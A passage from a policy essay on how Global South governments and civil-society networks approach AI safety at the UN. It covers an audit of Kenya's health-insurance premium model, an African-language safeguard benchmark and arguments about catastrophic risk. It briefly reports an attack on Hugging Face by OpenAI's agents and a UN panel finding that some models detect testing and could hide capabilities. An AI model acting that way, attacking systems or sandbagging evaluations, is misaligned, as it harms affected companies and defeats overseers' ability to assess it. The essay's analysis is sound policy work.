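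Orembo also argues that many safety tools depend on institutions that poorer countries may lack. A company's published report on its model's failures helps people only where a journalist will read it, a regulator can act on it and a court will hear the case. Costa Rica's science minister made a related argument in the Dialogue's session on safety, saying that concentrated AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks.

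Other groups extend the definition of harm to the production of AI, including badly paid data labelling and content moderation, the mining of critical minerals, and the water and energy that data centres use. The Global Digital Justice Forum adds that intellectual property rules have let companies take local knowledge without paying for it. The Forum and the Alliance blame much of this on a handful of American and Chinese companies, which they say control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. The Scientific Panel similarly puts the two countries' share of known AI supercomputers at 90%, although it counted by country rather than by company.

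This definition is hard to turn into a test. An evaluator can check whether a model gives dangerous advice in Swahili, but no model evaluation will show whether a cobalt miner earned a fair wage. Labour law, trade rules and environmental permits deal with such questions more directly. The groups would probably answer that companies have escaped those laws too. That may be true, but it is a reason to strengthen the laws rather than to give mining disputes to an AI safety institute.

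### What the networks asked for in 2026

In its April submission to the UN, the Global South Alliance called for the Geneva meeting to agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that are unacceptable because they endanger human rights and democracy. It also wanted a shared understanding of how to apply moratoria to such systems. It warned of "ethics dumping", in which companies test experimental AI in countries without rules against it.

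In *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global South Alliance asked for money for evaluations in many languages, for benchmarks that suit local conditions, and for regional testing centres and independent audits led by institutions in developing countries. Auditors would examine systems before governments used them in areas such as welfare, health, migration and policing. Companies that call a product safe would have to disclose their test conditions and the failure rates for each language and gender.

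A week after the Alliance's submission to the UN, the Global Digital Justice Forum's own submission to the United Nations asked governments to replace voluntary safety commitments with binding standards. It cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as evidence that harms are growing. The two networks then published shared demands in the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026), issued three days before the Dialogue. The full text, which CIPESA (2026) reproduces, has five demands:

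- an end to "AI extractivism", with AI developed under the precautionary principle, which calls for protective action before there is full proof of harm
- common but differentiated responsibilities, with global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure in the South
- a worldwide moratorium on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons, and a binding treaty on multinational companies
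- rules on data that respect "development sovereignty" and communities' rights over their data
- a public computing facility, a "CERN for AI", with research centres linked through a central hub

Research ICT Africa's *Embedding justice from Geneva to South Africa, the Sahel and onwards* (2026) reports that the organisation's director, Pria Chetty, called at the Dialogue for a "sequenced, measurable" roadmap for global AI governance.

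Both networks also answered the UN's question about which themes were urgent. Governments had favoured capacity-building. The Forum chose capacity-building, safety, human rights and AI's social effects. The Alliance did not include capacity-building among its four choices, although it asked for it elsewhere in the form. This suggests that governments and other respondents have different priorities within developing countries too, though two networks are a small sample.

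The Alliance's answer also makes the consultation's main result harder to interpret. The Alliance ticked "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and explained that trustworthiness must include democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical reliability. Some respondents who put safety first may therefore have been thinking of welfare systems and police cameras, and the ranking does not show how many were worried about frontier models.

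### Where they part from their governments

The networks and the G77 both want public money for computing and skills, a larger say for developing countries, and room for national differences. The Forum recommends the BRICS leaders' statement on AI as a model because of its attention to sovereignty.

The G77 and civil society groups disagree most about the role of the state. In Geneva, the G77 asked for policy space and did not mention human rights. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published that month, five coalitions including the Alliance and the Forum asked governments to treat AI governance as a fundamental human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one". Unlike policy space, human rights law protects people from their own government. A moratorium on spyware and facial recognition in public places would stop some G77 governments from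 buying systems they want.

The groups are also less sure than governments are that access to AI is a benefit. The Forum complains that powerful countries press poorer ones, anxious to catch up, into unfair trade and technology deals. It fears that efforts to close the AI divide will bring people into the AI economy on bad terms. On this view, a government that gets cheap computing from a foreign supplier may end up worse off. G77 diplomats also worry about dependence, but they generally ask for more technology, while the Forum wants different technology, controlled by the communities that use it.

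Some governments are much closer than others to the civil society groups' positions. Uruguay invoked human rights law when it spoke on its own behalf in Geneva, and Brazil's AI bill would ban social scoring by public authorities. Orembo serves on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, so some of these ideas may reach governments through the people who help draft their policies.

### Health insurance in Kenya

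A recent case in Kenya illustrates the danger of leaving governments to judge their own systems. Over 80% of the country's workers are in the informal sector and have no formal tax or employment records, so the Social Health Authority uses a statistical model to estimate their household income and requires them to pay 2.75% of that estimate for public health insurance. The model has set premiums for millions of people.

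Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya* explains how journalists audited the model over more than ten months with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. The model weights 43 variables, including roof material and the sex of the head of the household, and adds up the results. The authority disclosed the variables and the formula only after Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to respond, and it did not release the weights.

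The journalists therefore rebuilt the model from the 2021 government survey of 17,000 households that the authority had used to train it. They fitted the model to 80% of the households, then compared its predictions with the recorded consumption of the other 20%. The rebuilt model overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and estimated only 16% correctly. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60% of the wealthiest. Of the households in the poorest 40%, it placed 39% above that group.

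This pattern results from the use of linear regression. The variables account for 66% of the variation in consumption among urban households and only 46% among rural ones. When the variables explain little, the model predicts consumption near the average, which is too high for the poor and too low for the rich. One elderly farming couple sometimes skipped meals, but they had a radio and a covered toilet, and the husband had completed a year of vocational school. Under the model, they would pay over 2.5 times the correct amount, or roughly 7% of what they live on instead of 2.75%.

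Just before the 2024 launch, the consultancy IDinsight warned the authority that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, reporting for Africa Uncensored, write that consultants considered the algorithm essentially unfixable. IDinsight had nevertheless proposed changes, but when the journalists tested them, the share of low-income households in the correct payment band fell from 54% to 47%.

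The authority maintains that the tool's design ensures fairness, equity and sustainable funding, according to *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* (Bosire, 2026). The audit has limits. The journalists tested a reconstruction, and the authority may have made adjustments that it did not disclose. They also compared the model's predictions with perfect knowledge of each household's consumption. Informal workers who joined the previous scheme paid a flat fee whatever their income, which was also hard on the poor, although joining was voluntary.

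Even with these limits, this is good evidence of a fault that affects very many people, and the usual remedies on either side of the UN debate would not have prevented it. The model is a simple regression based on a method from the 1990s, so no frontier test would cover it. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, but those institutes examine advanced models. Policy space would not have helped either, because Kenya itself chose the system. A local auditor with the power to see the weights and delay the launch could have prevented much of the harm, and the Alliance is asking for such auditors.

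### Safeguards in African languages

Recent measurements strongly support the networks' request for multilingual evaluations. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) examined how AI systems handle harmful requests in ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They used an AI model to write scenarios for each country, and three local annotators checked whether these were plausible and culturally accurate. For each scenario, the researchers produced two harmless and two harmful requests on the same topic, so a system could not do well just by reacting to a sensitive topic. Native speakers labelled the requests, nearly 10,000 of which formed the test.

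The simplest task was to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Companies often use a separate "guardrail" model to screen users' requests this way. In the African languages, nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53.1% or less on F1, a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. About half of the requests were harmful, so random guessing would score around 50%. General-purpose models were better at spotting danger, but models scored below 60% on the harder question of how to respond appropriately.

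When models gave no help with a harmful request, it was often because their command of the language was too poor to produce a useful answer. Development-first governments want companies to improve their models in languages like Hausa or Wolof. As that happens, this accidental protection will disappear unless safety training in those languages improves as well.

Azime and colleagues also found that small models can help reduce the problem. The small guardrail models they trained on their data performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. The study's main weakness is that an AI system wrote the requests in English and software translated them. Native speakers corrected the results, but real users may phrase their requests differently.

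*LSR* (2026), a paper on a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training on human feedback cuts harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of training data, but by only 20% in languages with little. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It finds that, inside the models, harmful requests in such languages connect only weakly to what the models learned about safety in English, though the evidence is correlational. The paper recommends going beyond translated English tests, which supports the Alliance's case for benchmarks that start from local conditions.

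These studies measured what models do in tests, and none counted people harmed. The medical examples are more worrying. Orembo cites the Scientific Panel's finding that translation systems have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", a mistake that could kill a patient if nobody noticed it.

### Dangers that have no victims yet

The Alliance wants AI governance to rest on "lived realities" and not mainly on "hypothetical future risks". One objection is that this method can only find harms that have already happened, so it cannot document an engineered pandemic before it starts. This limit matters because a catastrophe may leave no chance to correct the mistake, whereas an unfair insurance premium can be refunded, at least in principle. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents strengthens the objection. It came less than three months after the Alliance made its submission on 30 April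 2026, when many people would have called such an attack hypothetical.

Few of the groups dismiss severe risk altogether. Orembo calls concerns about deception, biological weapons and loss of human control "legitimate". The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) in Delhi, an Alliance member, was less receptive to these concerns. In a joint submission, CCG and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity", although they kept cybersecurity among their priorities (CCG and GNI, 2026).

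The coalitions' report after Geneva comes closest to the frontier-risk agenda. Its proposed red lines include AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and AI that enables lethal force. The coalitions warn that human oversight becomes more urgent as AI agents work across more applications and devices. They also want a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing AI as well as using it. Taken literally, that could be stricter than testing before release, since a developer might have to show that a model was safe enough to train. The coalitions do not explain how the precautionary approach would apply to frontier training, and they do not list loss of human control as a separate red line.

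The groups' best reply to the objection is that the same institutions can deal with both kinds of danger. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, partly because few African countries could afford their own. Its staff could check whether a medical model works in Amharic and also help test imported frontier systems. Funders already support both kinds of work. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* (2025) describes an African hub on AI safety, peace and security within a programme funded by Canada and Britain.

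This reply is convincing for some tasks and weak for others. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Hausa protects local users and closes a gap that an attacker might exploit. A legal duty to report incidents would be useful for both a faulty welfare system and an escaped agent. But the skills needed to audit Kenya's insurance model, such as analysing household surveys and using access-to-information law, would contribute little to testing a model for biological misuse. That takes biologists, secure facilities and access to the model before release, which African institutions would have to negotiate with companies in the United States or China.

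## Would AI catastrophes hit developing countries hardest?

A smaller group of researchers, many of them African, focus on possible future disasters rather than the existing harms that concern civil society groups. They argue that developing countries should care about severe AI risk out of self-interest, because a catastrophe that a rich country could survive might ruin a poor one. If they are right, poor countries have more reason to worry about such risks than rich ones do, contrary to the claim that this worry is a luxury.

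### The argument and its later versions

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, made the fullest case, for a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Such AI will reach every country, wherever companies build it.
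2. Many developing countries have weak institutions, recurring wars, and economies that depend on cheap labour.
3. The dangers of AI work through these weaknesses.
4. So the same technology will do more damage there than in rich countries.

They conclude that these countries should try to influence highly capable AI while companies are still developing it. Regulating it at home later would achieve little, since people could get round a ban with a virtual private network and the data centres might be abroad.

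The paper names six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death caused by AI that pursues goals of its own. Manipulation and cultural loss would mostly happen slowly. The case on manipulation is also shaky. It relies on surveys in which people in developing countries trusted AI more than people elsewhere did, but Pew's face-to-face interviews in eight developing countries found more concern than excitement about AI.

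Other papers make similar claims. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, had already asked what part Global South countries could play in governing catastrophic AI risk. Segun and colleagues call the risks to African communities "no less urgent, and potentially more severe", even though fewer people there use AI. Tombe and Kilungu, in *Priorities for Africa*, likewise argue that Africa is more exposed to harm and has little infrastructure or influence. These findings are not all independent, because Cecil Abungu, who led the 2023 and 2024 papers, also co-wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues, which cites the 2024 paper to support its claim about these risks.

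### Breaking the risk into parts

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful later version of this argument. It divides risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is the source of danger, such as a new virus. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, such as a shortage of nurses. Exposure is how much people and systems come into contact with the hazard.

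They give the example of malaria, which the World Health Organization tried to eradicate worldwide from 1955, using much the same methods everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the disease was widespread and health services were too weak to treat existing cases. Africa faced the same hazard as other regions but was more vulnerable and more exposed to it.

A fourth factor, the capacity to recover, matters just as much to who would suffer most. Ireri and colleagues illustrate it with a $200 billion disaster, which would equal about 150% of Kenya's annual output and twenty times its foreign reserves, but about 6% of the United Kingdom's annual output. The UK government could also borrow whatever its reserves did not cover.

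The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the same hazard would cause a larger dollar loss in a larger economy. An attack that closed every bank for a month, for example, would cost Britain far more than Kenya. If each country instead lost 5% of its GDP, Kenya would lose $6.5 billion, which its $10 billion in reserves would cover, while Britain would lose $180 billion, slightly more than its $175 billion in reserves. Britain would probably still recover faster, since it can borrow on better terms and insurers would pay for more of the damage. But that gap would come from credit and insurance, and would be much smaller than the $200 billion example suggests.

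Ireri and colleagues set their threshold for a severe economic loss at 5% of GDP, alongside a threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured. The harm must also be sudden, and it must not have happened without frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. That is several hundred times the GDP of São Tomé and Príncipe, which is about $822 million, so the loss of the country's whole economy would not count as catastrophic by the companies' monetary measure.

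### Engineered disease

There is fairly good evidence that AI could give someone without much training step-by-step help in designing and making a pathogen. The international report led by Bengio finds that AI systems seem able to help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies still need to confirm this. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 such tools across 76 countries, so the danger extends beyond the countries with frontier laboratories.

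Vulnerability is easier to document. According to Ireri and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal care. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. Africa also has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, which strain its health services but give their staff considerable practice.

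Vaccine access during COVID-19 gives a rough measure of the difference between richer and poorer countries. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the United States started vaccinating on 14 December 2020 and Zambia in mid-April 2021. It also reports that by 1 October 2021 richer countries had given more than 100 doses per 100 people on average, while low-income countries had given 3.6.

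Suppose a single wave arrives just after that date and infects half of each country's population. Without a vaccine, 1% of those infected die, or 100,000 people. Two doses cut a person's risk of dying by 90%.

| Roll-out | Doses per 100 people | People with two doses | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 14 December, at the richer countries' pace | 100 | 50% | 55,000 |
| Starts mid-April, at the same pace | 58 | 29% | 73,900 |
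| Starts mid-April, with low-income countries' supply | 3.6 | 1.8% | 98,400 |

Starting four months late causes about 18,900 deaths, and the slow supply of doses afterward causes another 24,500.

The example assumes that the two countries are alike in age, social contact, medical care and restrictions. It also assumes that doses arrive at a steady rate, that everyone vaccinated gets two, and that the vaccine prevents deaths but does not slow the spread. The infection rate, death rate and 90% figure are illustrative round numbers, and the last row uses an average for low-income countries rather than Zambia's own figure. The most important assumption is that a vaccine exists and works. If someone designed a pathogen to resist vaccines, both countries would lose 100,000 people and this source of inequality would disappear.

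Age matters too. COVID-19 killed mainly older people, which gave countries with young populations some protection. An engineered disease might not spare the young.

Gozzi and colleagues built a much more realistic model, with age groups, several variants and vaccines that reduce transmission. They fitted it to recorded deaths in twenty poorer countries between October 2020 and October 2021, then changed only the vaccine roll-out. Vaccinating at the American pace would have prevented 54% to 94% of deaths, depending on the country. Starting on the American date with no extra doses would have prevented 6% to 50%. In Indonesia, the faster pace would have saved about 149,000 lives and the earlier start about 38,000. In Zambia, where doses were very scarce, the earlier start would have saved about 4,000.

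Direct evidence on the effects of delay is weaker. *The impact of delayed access to COVID-19 vaccines* (Duroseau, Kipshidze and Limaye, 2023) found that low-income countries gave their first dose about 90 days after high-income countries on average. Each extra day of delay relative to high-income countries was associated with more cases, but the association with deaths was not statistically significant. Many poor countries tested few people and recorded deaths badly, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

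Low-income countries spent more than 30% of their health budgets on COVID-19, compared with 8% in high-income countries, according to *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19*. That money could not pay for malaria treatment or care during childbirth.

### Cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and power

AI can find flaws in software and attack many systems at once. The damage spreads because hospitals need electricity, and banks and power companies need working networks. Ireri and colleagues argue that African infrastructure is interdependent in this way and has very little spare capacity, since fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time.

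That figure is ambiguous, though. A clinic that loses power every week may have paper records and a generator, while a hospital in London may have no plan for an outage and no staff who remember working without computers. But a poor country may have only a handful of engineers who can restore a damaged grid, so a similar outage could last much longer there.

No AI-driven cyberattack has yet been a national catastrophe anywhere, so the evidence consists of smaller cases. Segun and colleagues report that criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to pose as relatives in mobile money scams, and that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024. The Kenyan figure counts threats rather than successful attacks, and many of them probably had no effect. The best-documented attack by AI agents, in July 2026, was on an American company.

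### War and the seizure of power

AI could make wars deadlier by letting small groups do what once took an army, such as aiming accurately or launching many drones together. It also keeps attackers further from danger, which may make leaders more willing to fight. This matters for developing countries because most wars happen there. Abungu and colleagues cite about 31 conflicts involving states in Africa in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017.

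One objection is that fighters in poor countries will lack the computing power or expertise. Abungu and colleagues reply that outside powers could supply the weapons, just as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have been accused of sending arms and drones to the warring sides in Sudan. Groups can also adapt commercial products or buy from smugglers, and prices tend to fall. This is a good reply because drones have spread in these ways.

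*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that people in the Global South face immediate dangers from surveillance and single-task weapons, and that rules triggered by large amounts of compute overlook these dangers. Such weapons may not involve frontier AI. A government that accepted the paper's argument would want arms export controls more than chatbot tests.

People could also use AI to incite violence. Ireri and colleagues describe how someone might use it to write messages tailored to local ethnic divisions, and how these could spread by radio, text message and word of mouth to people who have never been online. A milder version of this happened in Kenya's 2022 election, when altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions.

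Someone trying to seize power normally needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and some may refuse. If AI watched opponents, censored the news and controlled weapons, fewer people would be in a position to refuse. Abungu and colleagues think this danger is greater where courts are corrupt, civil society is short of money and privacy laws are weak or missing. Most of the evidence that they and Segun's group offer is about ordinary repression. For example, Ugandan police said that facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the police would use it against the opposition.

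Abungu and colleagues also point to history. By about 1980, roughly 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military rule, and Uruguay was among the Latin American countries with dictatorships. But Uruguay is now a stable democracy, so a country's past may reveal little about its future. The people with the earliest access to the most powerful systems will also be in the United States and China, so a seizure of power that depended on a lead in AI could well happen there first.

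### Jobs and export earnings

Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour, first in factories and more recently in call centres and software services. If AI can do this work, foreign companies may automate it and move it back to their own countries. The exporting country then loses jobs, tax revenue and foreign currency, while most of the gains go to the countries that own the AI. Abungu and colleagues take this mechanism from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, so it has more formal theory behind it than the other channels do.

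Whether it would be a catastrophe depends on how quickly it happens. A country that earned 8% of its GDP from call centres would cross the 5% threshold if it lost two-thirds of that income within a year. If the loss took fifteen years, it would be a serious but familiar economic problem, and governments would have time to respond. Segun and colleagues cite a forecast that India and sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two-thirds of the world's new workers in the coming years, so even a slow loss of entry-level jobs would affect many people.

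AI could also help these countries. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a best case in which very capable AI gives everyone knowledge and essential services, wherever they live. In its worst case, people who are already marginalized become irrelevant to the world economy. The paper does not show which case is more likely, and the same technology could produce some of both.

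### Who would suffer first, and who most

The most obvious objection, that countries which use fewer computers have less to lose, is largely right for direct damage from cyberattacks. A village that keeps its savings in cash will not lose them to a hacked bank. But using fewer computers doesn't protect a country from a disease, which spreads without the internet, or from a collapse in export orders. Ireri and colleagues add that people who are offline can still be harmed by decisions that outsiders use AI to make about them. The protection is also shrinking, because governments that put development first are trying to digitise as fast as they can. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

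The leading AI states may be struck first. They host the laboratories from which a system might escape, and they are each other's most likely targets. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, identifies information technology, finance and national security as especially vulnerable sectors, and all three are largest in rich countries. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined by measures such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They rated the vulnerability of sectors and types of actor, not countries, so their ratings don't show which countries are most vulnerable.

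The countries that suffer first in a catastrophe do not always suffer most. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries reported the most cases and deaths. Duroseau and colleagues cite later estimates of deaths above the normal level, which were highest per person in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

Supporters of the argument also reply that defences built in rich countries will reach everyone else late. Their best evidence is COVID-19. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates from official death counts that vaccines prevented about 14.4 million deaths in their first year. But the scheme governments had set up to share doses missed its target of covering 20% of people by the end of 2021. By then, high-income countries had vaccinated 75–80% of their populations and low-income countries less than 10%, according to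 *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

How well this applies depends on the defence. Copying a software fix costs almost nothing, and a company can send it to Nairobi and New York on the same day, although someone still has to install it. Vaccines, hospital beds and trained engineers are scarce, and rich countries tend to buy them first. The claim that defences reach poorer countries late is therefore persuasive for disease, fairly persuasive for power grids, and weak for flaws in widely used software.

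Delay can also harm rich countries, because an outbreak that continues in one place can return to another. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more generally that states which import AI are often less able to oversee it, while well-governed states remain exposed through shared networks and supply chains.

The claim that developing countries would suffer most can apply only to catastrophes short of extinction, since extinction would leave nobody better off than anybody else. Abungu and colleagues do not really dispute this. On mass death, they argue that it would be particularly unfair for technology that mainly benefits rich countries to kill people in poor ones, and they appeal to the value that many communities place on future generations. They could argue more simply that a country has every reason to want to prevent the death of its entire population, whether or not its neighbours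 would lose everyone too.

Ireri and colleagues reach a similar view about AI that pursues the wrong goals. A system that has learned to exploit a flaw in its instructions will do so "in Lagos or London", although Africa's languages and conditions may expose such failures sooner because they differ from those the system was trained on.

The case that poorer countries would be hit hardest is good for disease, plausible for war and lost exports, and mostly conjecture for cyberattacks and seizures of power. Nearly all of it is reasoning and analogy. Ireri and colleagues offer guidance for future studies, such as having AI specialists estimate what a model can do while African health officials and conflict analysts estimate what would follow locally. A good start would be to run a model like that of Gozzi and colleagues with a range of engineered diseases, including ones that no vaccine stops,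 and see how often poorer countries fare worse.

### Why few governments use the argument

It is hard to find a government that makes the full argument. Liberia came closest in its warning to the Security Council, whereas Pakistan complained there about exclusion. Small island states built much of their climate diplomacy on the claim that they would suffer most, but no group of countries has done the same for AI.

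In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) graded African countries' AI documents on how much they stressed development and safety. They read 35 speeches and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with thirteen national strategies and the Union's own. Every strategy put a high emphasis on development. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Morocco was the most cautious country, and the only one to get the top grade for safety in both its strategy and its speeches. When governments discussed danger, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They said little about concentrated power or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems.

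The sample leaves out most African countries. It also includes only statements mainly about AI, so a warning in a speech about health or defence would not appear. The grades are the researchers' own judgements. Still, the governments in the sample have thought most about AI, and others have probably said less.

Iluobe and Selvan accept that short budgets explain part of the pattern. They add that disinformation and bias fit within existing laws and have victims whom a politician can name, whereas the larger dangers are diffuse and hard to turn into policy. They also suspect that technology companies influence which problems governments notice. The deployment risks that Orembo describes may also seem more pressing to African governments.

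The argument is also awkward for a government to make. A minister who says that the country's hospitals and power grid could not cope may frighten investors, whereas asking for computing power makes the country look ambitious. When the risk is authoritarian rule, the government itself is the danger, and a ruler who uses facial recognition against the opposition is unlikely to cite that as a reason for international controls.

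The case for access also leads to projects a minister can announce, such as a data centre or a training scheme. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups, national policies that cover highly capable AI, and coalitions to press companies and Western governments. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* is more concrete and proposes that the Africa AI Council set up a permanent regional task force. All of these measures would require money and staff time now, and if they worked, nobody would see the disaster they had prevented.

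## Attempts to join safety and inclusion

Few governments in the Global South say they need rules on frontier AI for their own protection. Advocates seeking their support have therefore tried to link safety to things these governments already ask for, such as information, tests in their own languages, institutions on their own continent and a say in decisions.

### One report on the divide and on severe risk

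The most ambitious attempt is the preliminary report that the Scientific Panel published in July 2026, because it presented both the AI divide and severe risk to every UN member in one document. Seventeen of the Panel's 40 members come from G77 countries and two from China. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. This makeup would make it hard for a developing country to dismiss the Panel's warnings as the view of a few rich countries.

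On severe risk, the Panel warned that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested and could hide their capabilities. The Panel also admitted a large gap in the evidence on how far AI raises the chance of a deliberate pandemic.

Several of the findings concern both safety and inclusion. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Open-weight models make a country less dependent on suppliers, but their developers cannot see or stop misuse. The Panel expects security concerns to keep the most powerful models restricted. It also suggests that threats to withdraw access to computing would be less effective if that access were wider.

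In Geneva, the Group of 77 used the findings on the divide but not the warnings about control, and concluded that the next phase of governance must focus on implementation. Governments often quote selectively, and a government that wanted to slow AI down could just as easily leave out the chapters on the divide.

Since then the Panel has published separate briefs on the two subjects, which makes selective quoting easier. The brief on loss of control, published on 21 September, the day Finland and Norway launched their Call, examines the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control,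 but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

The brief on capacity-building followed in November. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, reports the Panel's finding that countries can build useful AI capacity without developing frontier models. Applications for specific tasks in health and farming already have documented benefits. This supports the case for joining safety and inclusion, because a country that does not need its own frontier model has less to fear from rules on such models. The Panel also repeated its warning about weaker safeguards in some languages, so a government that reads only this brief will still see one of the safety findings.

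The Panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states, so developing countries could ask it to study which of them an engineered disease or a large cyberattack would hurt most.

### Doubts about the Panel's independence

Shared evidence is useful only if governments trust the people who assemble it. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth pay for a body that warns about concentrated power, though they do not say that anyone has captured the Panel.

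They also complain that the Panel plays down disagreement. Its mandate is to record both consensus and dispute, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell whether, for example, the members from Nigeria and India disagreed with those from the United States about which risks matter most.

Their claim that the report emphasizes frontier risk and covers existing inequalities thinly is less convincing. Of the eight headings in the main evidence chapter, two are mostly about controlling and measuring advanced AI, three are about concentration, uneven results and the AI divide, and two more cover disinformation and human rights. Their stronger criticism is that the Panel warns against developers' self-assessments while relying on much evidence from developers. The problem is worse because the Panel repeatedly cites the *International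 AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also led, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the 134 developing countries in the G77, describes a dispute over what the Panel's independence should mean. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, while rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance, yet four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. Governments also did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the Panel's secretariat, but the head of that office now coordinates it.

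More government control would give the South a larger say, but it would give the same power to any government that wanted to soften a warning. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and Oweke says approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. Publishing members' interests and donors' payments would cost little and would not give anybody a veto.

Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, goes further and calls the Panel redundant because UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency already do its work. Both agencies work on AI, but neither has a mandate to assess its risks and capabilities regularly. A stronger reason to doubt the Panel is that it cannot test a model that a poor country is worried about. It summarises other people's research and has no laboratory or power of inspection.

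### Testing models in more languages

At the New Delhi summit, companies made two voluntary commitments, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which include some testing. Participants included global frontier companies and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

Under the commitment on usage, Nolan reports, companies analyse how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit in India*, India's IT ministry wanted evidence for policies on jobs, skills and productivity. The commitment is mainly a development measure. A labour ministry could learn which occupations are changing, though the same data might also reveal common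 kinds of misuse. Anthropic had described a tool for such analysis in 2024, so not every company had to start something new. In July 2026 the Scientific Panel found that developers still had no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Without one, a ministry cannot reliably compare different companies' figures.

The commitment on multilingual evaluation joins safety and inclusion more directly. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it. They also note that it is not binding. A company could measure how well its model answers questions in Hindi and call that a multilingual evaluation, without checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Hindi.

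The problem remained at the end of the year. The Panel's November brief reported large performance gaps in many languages, and the AfriGuard study found similar weaknesses in safeguards. Neither result shows whether the companies kept their promise, because a company can test a model, find a fault and release the model anyway. The Geneva summit in June 2027 would be a good time for each signatory to say which languages it has tested and what it changed as a result.

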